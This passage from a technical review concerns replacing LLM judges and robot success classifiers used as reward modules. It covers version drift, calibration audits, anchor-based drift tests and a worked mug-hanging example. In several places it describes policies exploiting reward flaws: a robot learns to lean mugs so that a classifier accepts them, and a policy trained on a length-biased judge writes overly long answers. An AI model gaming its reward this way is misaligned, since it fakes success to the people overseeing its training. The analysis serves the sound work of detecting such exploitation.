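1. Withhold the new version if more than half of its scores are identical, or if the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30.
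2. Rescore everything, or keep the old version, if the two versions' rankings agree less well than repeated runs of either version do.
3. Calibrate if more than 10 per cent of the anchors cross the threshold for acceptance.

The check for identical scores is essential because, with resampled anchors, the separation test alone detected the collapsed Mistral judge only 51 per cent of the time. About 24 anchors were enough for working judges, provided the anchors included both clean and flawed examples.

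Zhang and Yang chose the audit's thresholds after the first results, so they tested them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5 per cent of the anchors crossed the acceptance threshold. The audit recommended calibration. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions' acceptance decisions differed for 33 per cent of proposals. Calibration reduced this to 19 per cent. The diagnosis based on the anchors was therefore right, but it underestimated the problem. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and the audit again recommended calibration.

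The second check is less convincing. For Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GPT, rankings agreed less well between versions than between repeated runs. Following the audit strictly would therefore mean rescoring for Qwen and GPT too, although Zhang and Yang treat both as suitable for calibration. They applied only the first and third checks in the tests on GPT and DeepSeek. The audit should detect a judge that has stopped distinguishing items, but it doesn't define how much reordering is acceptable. Even for Qwen, a linear conversion of old scores removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed.

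### Essays graded by successive versions

In a larger audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and found shifts in both directions.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
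| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All 12 models' scores had correlations with human grades between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a correlation, so a correlation can't detect a change of origin. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed the apparent 133-point drop. Calibration helped much less with individual essays, reducing the typical error across all judges from 191 points to 160, or to 154 with a straight-line conversion. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

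Sunkavalli also calculated how many essays one would need to score with both versions to detect each shift. Twenty essays gave at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. All the models ran on a commercial platform, so the changes could come from the serving software as well as from new weights.

### When the critique changes along with the grade

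The largest shifts come from peer review. Guo (2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*) had commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the decisions were known. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the later Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the later Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In every comparison, the later model placed 43 to 79 percentage points fewer papers on the accept side, and no paper moved up. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share fell from 62 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 10 per cent with Opus 5.5.

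Even when told that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted, the older Opus accepted 92 per cent and the newer one 12 per cent, which is the 79-point difference. The rating scale made such differences more likely. It ran from 1 to 4, but the 20 models tested gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a small change in severity could move a paper from weak acceptance to weak rejection.

The two Opus versions agreed more closely on how papers ranked than on which ones to accept. Each version estimated every paper's percentile among all submissions, and on 57 papers these estimates correlated at 0.73, even though the accept shares differed by 44 percentage points. When each version accepted the 30 per cent of papers it ranked highest, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. Setting a separate cut-off for each version is a simple form of calibration.

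Guo then separated the judge's reading of a paper from its grading. A program removed every score and recommendation from the reviews by both Opus versions, and each version rated all the stripped critiques without seeing the papers. On 79 papers, the change in accept share splits into three parts:

−51 ≈ −35 + 14 − 30.

The −35 is the effect of replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's. The +14 means that the newer version was more lenient when both rated the same critique. The stripped critiques don't explain the −30, which arises because each version gave a paper a different rating from the one it gave its own critique of that paper. The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older one 12. According to another model, the papers' text supported more than 80 per cent of both versions' criticisms.

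In Zhang and Yang's formula, this means that the assessments z(x) changed as well as the weights and the curve. Their own data also suggest this. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the substance of the written comments stayed the same in 46 per cent of cases for Qwen, 19 per cent for Gemma and 16 per cent for Mistral. Converting final scores can't restore an observation that is missing from the new version's assessments.

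### Better averages with new mistakes

An update can also improve a judge's average while undoing judgements that used to be right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. From Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5, accuracy rose, but 5.7 per cent of judgements went from right to wrong. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28 per cent did. (The paper describes this as a share of the previously correct judgements, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which is possible only if it is a share of all judgements.)

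Whether that second update improved the judge depended on the prompt. On one of the two test sets, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent with a direct prompt, but rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent when the model answered a fixed list of questions about each passage. Engineers who tuned a prompt to the old version may therefore lose the most from a replacement.

Other updates made little difference to accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested MiniMax's models on choosing the better of two answers, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next. Switching to another provider can be more disruptive. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026) compared how five judges from three providers ranked the same nine chatbots, and their agreement with the human ranking varied from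 0.17 to 0.89.

### A judge that seemed to change under a fixed name

A language-model judge may change even when engineers keep using the same model name. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, describes a possible case involving a dated version of GPT-4o. Unlike the other version studies, this one includes a very simple policy, consisting of weights for choosing among 11 ways of instructing a model. GPT-4o compared each answer with one produced using a standard instruction. The chosen instruction's weight rose if its answer won and fell if it lost.

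Liu measured how far earlier training on text tasks altered the weights that the policy later learned on tasks about images:

γ = ‖w_after text − w_image only‖ / ‖w_image only‖.

A γ of 0 means that the earlier training made no difference. In May 2026, γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and model name, it was exactly 0 in all eight. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it.

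That is an inference, and other explanations are plausible. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which may have supplied another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on their answers. An exact zero in every run could also mean that the judge returned no usable verdicts and the weights never changed. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result as a data artefact because its accuracy was exactly zero.

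On 27 June, Liu used the same GPT-4o version through a different service, and the strong effect returned. This makes a lasting change by OpenAI less likely and a problem with the first reseller more likely. Whatever the cause, using the same model name did not guarantee the same reward. Regularly scoring an anchor set would have helped show whether the judge had changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops this approach (see *Procedures for changing a reward module*).

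### What carries over to rewards for robots

The three kinds of change can occur in any scorer, so engineers can run the same audit on stored robot videos. Trusted labels may be easier to obtain for these videos. Guo found that one reviewer's rating of a conference paper correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others, whereas an engineer can use a ruler to check whether a drawer is open. The anchors must come from the robot's own task and include its typical failures, because Mistral collapsed on proposals but not on code.

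These percentages don't carry over to policy training, because they describe texts that people wrote without trying to please the judge, while training pushes a policy toward whatever earns a high score. Zhang and Yang tested a mild form of this optimization by revising 40 proposals six times in response to a judge's feedback. The proposals improved, with no clear sign that the revisions exploited that particular judge. However, six revisions are far fewer than the thousands of rollouts in robot training, and a visual judge can also change in what it perceives.

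The advice to calibrate after an origin change is safe to follow only when the score is read once, for example to select rollouts for imitation. When a policy collects the score at every step, a uniform shift can cause a robot to learn to wait (see *When two versions of a reward ask for the same behaviour*). Rescaling rewards within a group of attempts, as Tang and colleagues did, removes a shift only if the shift is the same for every attempt.

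A change in the curve g can alter behaviour even if every rollout keeps its rank. Similarly, retraining on Cabi and colleagues' sketches could make a robot hold its block instead of trying to stack it. To prevent this, engineers would have to convert the new scores back to the old scale before using them as rewards.

A policy can stop learning if the new judge gives too many attempts the same score. Suppose a judge scores 93 per cent of attempts the same, as the new Mistral did with proposals, and the algorithm compares attempts in groups of eight. If the scores were independent, all eight would be equal in 0.93⁸ = 56 per cent of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those. In most other groups, a single attempt would differ. Many algorithms measure each score in standard deviations from the group's average, which would put that attempt about 2.6 away, however trivial the reason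 for its score. Uninformative groups are common even with a working reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model with a language-model judge, and all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57 per cent of groups.

Replacing a judge doesn't always alter the conclusions. *Firefly* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools, with another model serving as both judge and simulator. It then retested 15 saved versions of the policy with two different models in that role. The success rates shifted almost uniformly, and the same saved version came out best each time. This suggests that the policy had not adapted to the flaws of its original judge, but the paper didn't train a new policy on either replacement.

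*QUBRIC* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment, although it compared different models as judges rather than successive versions of one. It trained language models from the same starting point and on the same data, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge gave results competitive with those from a 235-billion-parameter judge and from Claude Sonnet. But the Sonnet judge tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy trained on it more often reached the length limit before finishing its answer.

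## Procedures for changing a reward module

No published experiment follows a robot from one version of its reward to the next, so engineers who have to change a reward module must borrow procedures from other fields. The general problem is well known in software engineering. Drawing on years of work on live systems at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that improving one model can harm another that uses its output.

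### Why a better scorer can make the robot worse

Sculley and colleagues call an input an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time, perhaps because it comes from another model or another team controls it. In their example, the input was badly calibrated from the start. The model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, so silently correcting the input disrupts the model. On a robot, the threshold, the critic and the policy have all adapted to the old scorer's mistakes in the same way.

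A correction cascade starts when engineers train a second model to adjust a faulty model's output instead of fixing the faulty model. Suppose a robot's scorer reads too low in evening light, giving 0.5 to a finished task and 0.2 to a near-miss. Engineers add a correction of 0.4 for evening frames, which raises the scores to 0.9 and 0.6, and set the reward threshold at 0.8. Later, somebody retrains the scorer, and it gives 0.9 and 0.5 in the evening without the correction. If the correction is still applied, the scores become 1.3 and 0.9, so the near-miss earns a reward. Engineers therefore can't install the better scorer without removing the correction. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest teaching the original model to handle the special case, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for it.

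Other programs may read the score without the scorer's maintainer knowing. A laboratory might use one score to reward the policy, pick rollouts for imitation and decide when to reset the scene. Listing every program that reads the score is therefore a sensible first step before any change.

### Pinning and labelling versions

The usual protection is to pin the version, which means using a frozen copy until somebody has fully tested a replacement. Sculley and colleagues warn that the copy may go stale and that maintaining several versions costs money. To pin a reward, engineers have to save the prompt, image preprocessing, frame selection and threshold along with the weights.

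Anyone changing a reward module needs to know which version produced each stored score. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge to decide whether a database query answers a user's question. It tags every published score with the judge model's name and release month, so "o3-2504" means OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. When the judge changes, old scores remain valid under their old tag. The tag is useful because agreement with human experts depends on the model. The same judging procedure agreed with experts on 91.8 per cent of examples with o3, 86.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84.6 per cent with DeepSeek-R1.

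Pei and colleagues replace the judge only if a candidate does better on all four of their measures of agreement with experts, over 585 examples. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because all four measures are calculated from the same counts of right and wrong verdicts, and none measures false acceptances separately. Suppose a test has 100 successes and 100 failures. The old version accepts 80 successes and 5 failures, and the new one accepts 95 successes and 10 failures. The new version scores higher on all four measures even though it accepts twice as many failures. A robot laboratory that adopts the rule should add a separate limit on false acceptances for each kind of failure.

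### When the provider sets the date

A laboratory can keep open weights indefinitely, but it can use a hosted model only until the provider withdraws it. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as an announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will shut it down in the near future. Google's (2026) changelog for its Gemini models shows that the notice can be short.

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown date | Notice |
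|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |

These were all preview models. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* gives two weeks as the minimum notice for previews, but the first model in the table got less. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises minimum notice periods and an email to active users, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. A robot project that depends on a hosted scorer therefore needs a tested replacement procedure before the provider announces a withdrawal.

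Providers sometimes redirect requests for a withdrawn model to a newer one instead of returning an error. After Gemini 3 Pro Preview shut down, its name pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, only eight weeks after making 3.7 generally available. Google Cloud also offers names that always point to the latest stable version. When the model computes a reward, redirection is worse than an error that stops the training run and leads somebody to investigate. The new model returns plausible scores, so training continues on a different reward.

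### A success classifier with a person on call

The best-documented routine for maintaining a robot's success classifier comes from work on testing policies rather than training them. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes three stations that test policies on robot arms around the clock. For each station, a person spends less than ten minutes collecting about 1,000 images of finished and unfinished tasks. The researchers then fine-tune PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to answer a question such as whether the drawer is open.

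The researchers use the classifier only if its accuracy is above 95 per cent. They test it on about 100 held-out images and also steer the robot by hand while the classifier labels every frame. If it falls short, they collect the images it got wrong and use them to retrain it. A test of 100 images is fairly rough, since a classifier that gets 96 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 90 to 99 per cent.

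At some stations the classifier can also output "invalid", for example when an object is out of reach. If the robot repeatedly fails to reset the scene, a program messages a person on call. People had to step in three times during a 24-hour run of about 850 attempts. After two months and roughly 200 hours of operation, the classifiers were still 96 per cent accurate. Lamps kept the lighting constant, which probably helped.

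The automatic success rates correlated at 0.94 with those from human-run tests, but individual results could be far off. For one cloth-folding policy, the system counted 12 successes in 50 attempts, while people counted 3 in a separate 50. In another set of 50 attempts, the system wrongly counted 3 as successes after failing to reset the scene. In training, this error would reward a robot for doing nothing. The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested were never trained against these classifiers, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the classifiers would hold up against a policy that learned to exploit their mistakes.

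### Has the policy changed, or the scorer?

If a robot's measured success rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the policy may have got worse or the scorer may have got stricter. *Who Drifted* presents a method for telling these apart and tests it on language-model judges that score chatbot answers and summaries. The method uses a set of items, called anchors, that people labelled before monitoring began. At regular intervals, for example after every fifth new item, a program picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The anchors never change, so a decline in the system being judged can't affect their scores.

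Let y be the judge's current score for an anchor and h its human label, both between 0 and 1. The program computes

g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 when judge and label agree. Let q₀ be the average of g over all anchors at the start, when engineers trusted the judge. The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become more lenient. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and after each anchor multiplies the stake by

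1 + λ(g − q₀),

where λ sets the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q₀ on average, so the stake has no tendency to grow. A second stake bets in the same way that the judge has become stricter.

A stake that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With two stakes, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10 per cent, however long engineers monitor the module and however often they check the result. Suppose q₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and a new version raises every score by 0.2. Then g rises by 0.1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the alarm comes after 32 anchors. Real scores vary, so the alarm would usually take longer.

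An ordinary significance test becomes more likely to raise a false alarm when engineers repeat it after every observation. When an unchanged judge scored chatbot answers, repeating the ordinary test at the 5 per cent level raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for the betting test.

A separate test checks the scores of new items for a fall in quality. If only this test raises an alarm, the alarm is attributed to a change in the product. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the cause is taken to be a change in the judge. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, which may set off the product alarm before enough anchors have been scored again.

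The method has a proven limit on only one of its two possible errors. If the judge has not changed, the method wrongly reports a change in the judge at most 10 per cent of the time, however bad the product becomes. If the judge has changed, the method wrongly attributes the change to the product whenever the product's alarm comes before the judge's by more than the waiting period. The paper's conclusion describes this second error as also capped at 10 per cent, but its proofs only give conditions that make the error rarer.

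In the experiments, detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often they were scored. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every fifth item. With 50 anchors and one scored after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each task. The new judge was more lenient, so it was very unlikely to trigger an alarm about falling quality. In a harder test with a stricter scoring prompt, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers when the waiting period was 50 items, and in 10 of 120 when it was 300.

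With a robot, the scene can change as well as the policy and the scorer. If the workshop lights dim, the scorer may start rejecting real successes, but its scores for the recorded anchors stay the same. The method would then wrongly attribute the drop in reward to the policy. Engineers could guard against this by putting the real objects into a few known positions before each session and checking how the scorer rates them.

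The test also measures only the average gap between scores and labels. A new version that scores wrong-object failures higher and other failures lower could leave that average unchanged. Separate tests for each kind of outcome would detect this, but each added test raises the alarm threshold. With three kinds, the stake would have to reach 60 instead of 20. These statistics are unnecessary for a pinned classifier that always gives the same output for the same image, because any difference in an anchor's score shows that something in the software has changed.

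### One robot, from version 1 to version 2

A hypothetical robot has to hang a mug on the left-hand hook of a rack. Its reward is 1 if a success classifier accepts the last frame and 0 otherwise. The policy has learned to lean the mug against the rack in a way that version 1 of the classifier often accepts, so the engineers have trained version 2 with more images of leaning mugs. They pause the policy's training and save the policy, critic, replay buffer, classifier and threshold together.

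Both versions of the reward module first score 600 recorded rollouts that neither has trained on. A person tugged each mug at the time of recording to check whether it was really hanging.

| Outcome | Anchors | Accepted by version 1 | Accepted by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left hook | 200 | 184 | 190 |
| Leaning against the rack | 200 | 60 | 6 |
| On the right hook | 100 | 2 | 22 |
| Other failure | 100 | 1 | 1 |

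Version 2 raises accuracy from 87 to 94 per cent but accepts 11 times as many mugs on the wrong hook. The 200-call audit for language-model judges could fail to detect this increase because it measures the overall separation between good and bad examples. The engineers watch the disagreements and notice that in nearly all of the new errors, the mug's handle faces the camera and hides the hook. A policy could learn to turn the mug that way. The engineers record new examples for training, keep the anchors out of the training set, and retrain version 2. It now accepts 1 of 100 new recordings of mugs on the wrong hook, though the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.

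Next, the current policy makes 200 new attempts, and a person again tugs every mug. The robot hangs 90 mugs correctly, leans 80 against the rack and fails in other ways with 30. Version 1 accepts 83 of the correctly hung mugs and 60 of the leaning ones, so the apparent success rate is 72 per cent. Version 2 accepts 86 correctly hung mugs and 3 leaning ones, which gives 45 per cent, the same as the true rate. Anyone who saw only the scores before and after the switch would think the robot had got much worse.

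Version 1 accepted 30 per cent of the leaning mugs in the anchor set but accepts 75 per cent of the fresh ones, because the policy has learned which poses it wrongly accepts. Testing on the anchor set alone would therefore have understated the problem. The two versions disagree on 62 of the fresh attempts. Watching those videos should take a few minutes, since Zhou and colleagues report that reviewing 50 attempts takes one or two minutes. Both versions wrongly accept the same 3 leaning mugs, so the person can find these errors only by tugging every mug, not by reviewing the disagreements.

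The engineers can now compare each failure's average reward with the overall average. Leaning mugs average 0.04 under version 2, far below the overall average of 0.45, so training should make them rarer. The engineers can't use this comparison to predict how often the policy will use the wrong hook, because it never did so in these 200 attempts.

Version 2 is clearly better on old frames with trusted labels, so the engineers next use it to relabel the rewards in a copy of the buffer, except those a person confirmed. They also correct the end-of-rollout marks and tag every reward with its version. They then train the critic on this copy before the robot moves again.

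The current policy leans the mug in 40 per cent of its attempts and might not unlearn this, so the engineers go back to a copy saved before the habit became common. They train two policies from this copy for the same number of attempts. The trial policy uses version 2 and the relabelled buffer, while the control uses version 1 and the original buffer. Without the control, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the new reward or from more training.

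Each policy then makes 100 attempts in mixed order, and the person who tugs the mugs doesn't know which policy is running. The control hangs 46 mugs correctly and leans 41, while the trial policy hangs 63 and leans 4. The trial policy's success rate is 17 points higher, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 31, but more training runs would be needed to rule out luck in training. Version 1's scores would have put the control ahead by about 73 to 61, which is why the outcome needs an independent measurement.

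The engineers adopt version 2 but let version 1 score the same rollouts for a while without affecting training. They decide beforehand what would make them go back, such as a drop in hand-checked successes or any regular use of the wrong hook. To go back, they restore the whole saved set, since the old classifier combined with the new critic and relabelled buffer would be another untested system. With a hosted scorer, they can't go back once the old version is shut down, so the trial has to finish before then.

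### How much evidence supports each step

Some of these steps rest on experiments, though few of the experiments involved a version change on a real robot.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Compare average rewards for each kind of failure | Correct predictions in nine robot studies by Luo and colleagues, all with frozen reward models |
| Relabel stored rewards | PEBBLE's comparison on one simulated walking task |
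| Return to an earlier policy | Wolf and colleagues' experiments with language models |
| Rescore anchors to detect a changed scorer | *Who Drifted*, on text judges only |
| Require 95 per cent accuracy and call a person when needed | Two months of use on real robots by Zhou and colleagues, without a comparison group |
| Pin versions, tag scores and keep a way back | Good practice, with no experiment that measures the benefit |
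| Train a control policy and measure outcomes independently | Ordinary experimental method, not yet applied to a published version change on a robot |

Most of the steps without experimental support take little effort. Tagging a score takes one line of code, and saving the old weights takes some disk space. The control policy is the exception because it doubles the robot time. A laboratory without that much robot time could still score stored rollouts with both versions of the module and check the outcomes by hand, but it would not know how much the new reward had changed what the robot learned.

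### The case for never changing the module

All this work is a good reason to leave a reward module alone. HIL-SERL worked well with frozen classifiers, and the AutoEval classifiers kept their accuracy for two months. Replacing a module also means exchanging flaws that engineers can learn and work around for unknown ones. Sculley and colleagues argue that a tiny gain in accuracy is rarely worth a large increase in a system's complexity.

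The risk can still grow after engineers freeze the module. The longer a policy trains, the more chances it has to find an error in the module, and the scene may change, as it did in the EvoHIL experiments. A hosted model may also become unavailable, even if the engineers want to keep using it.

For a short project in a controlled workspace, it is probably best to change the reward module only between training runs. A known exploit is a good reason to stop a run early. Once a policy works well enough, engineers can stop training it, and errors in the reward module can then no longer alter its behaviour. The module is then useful only for monitoring, where a wrong score may still mislead the engineers.
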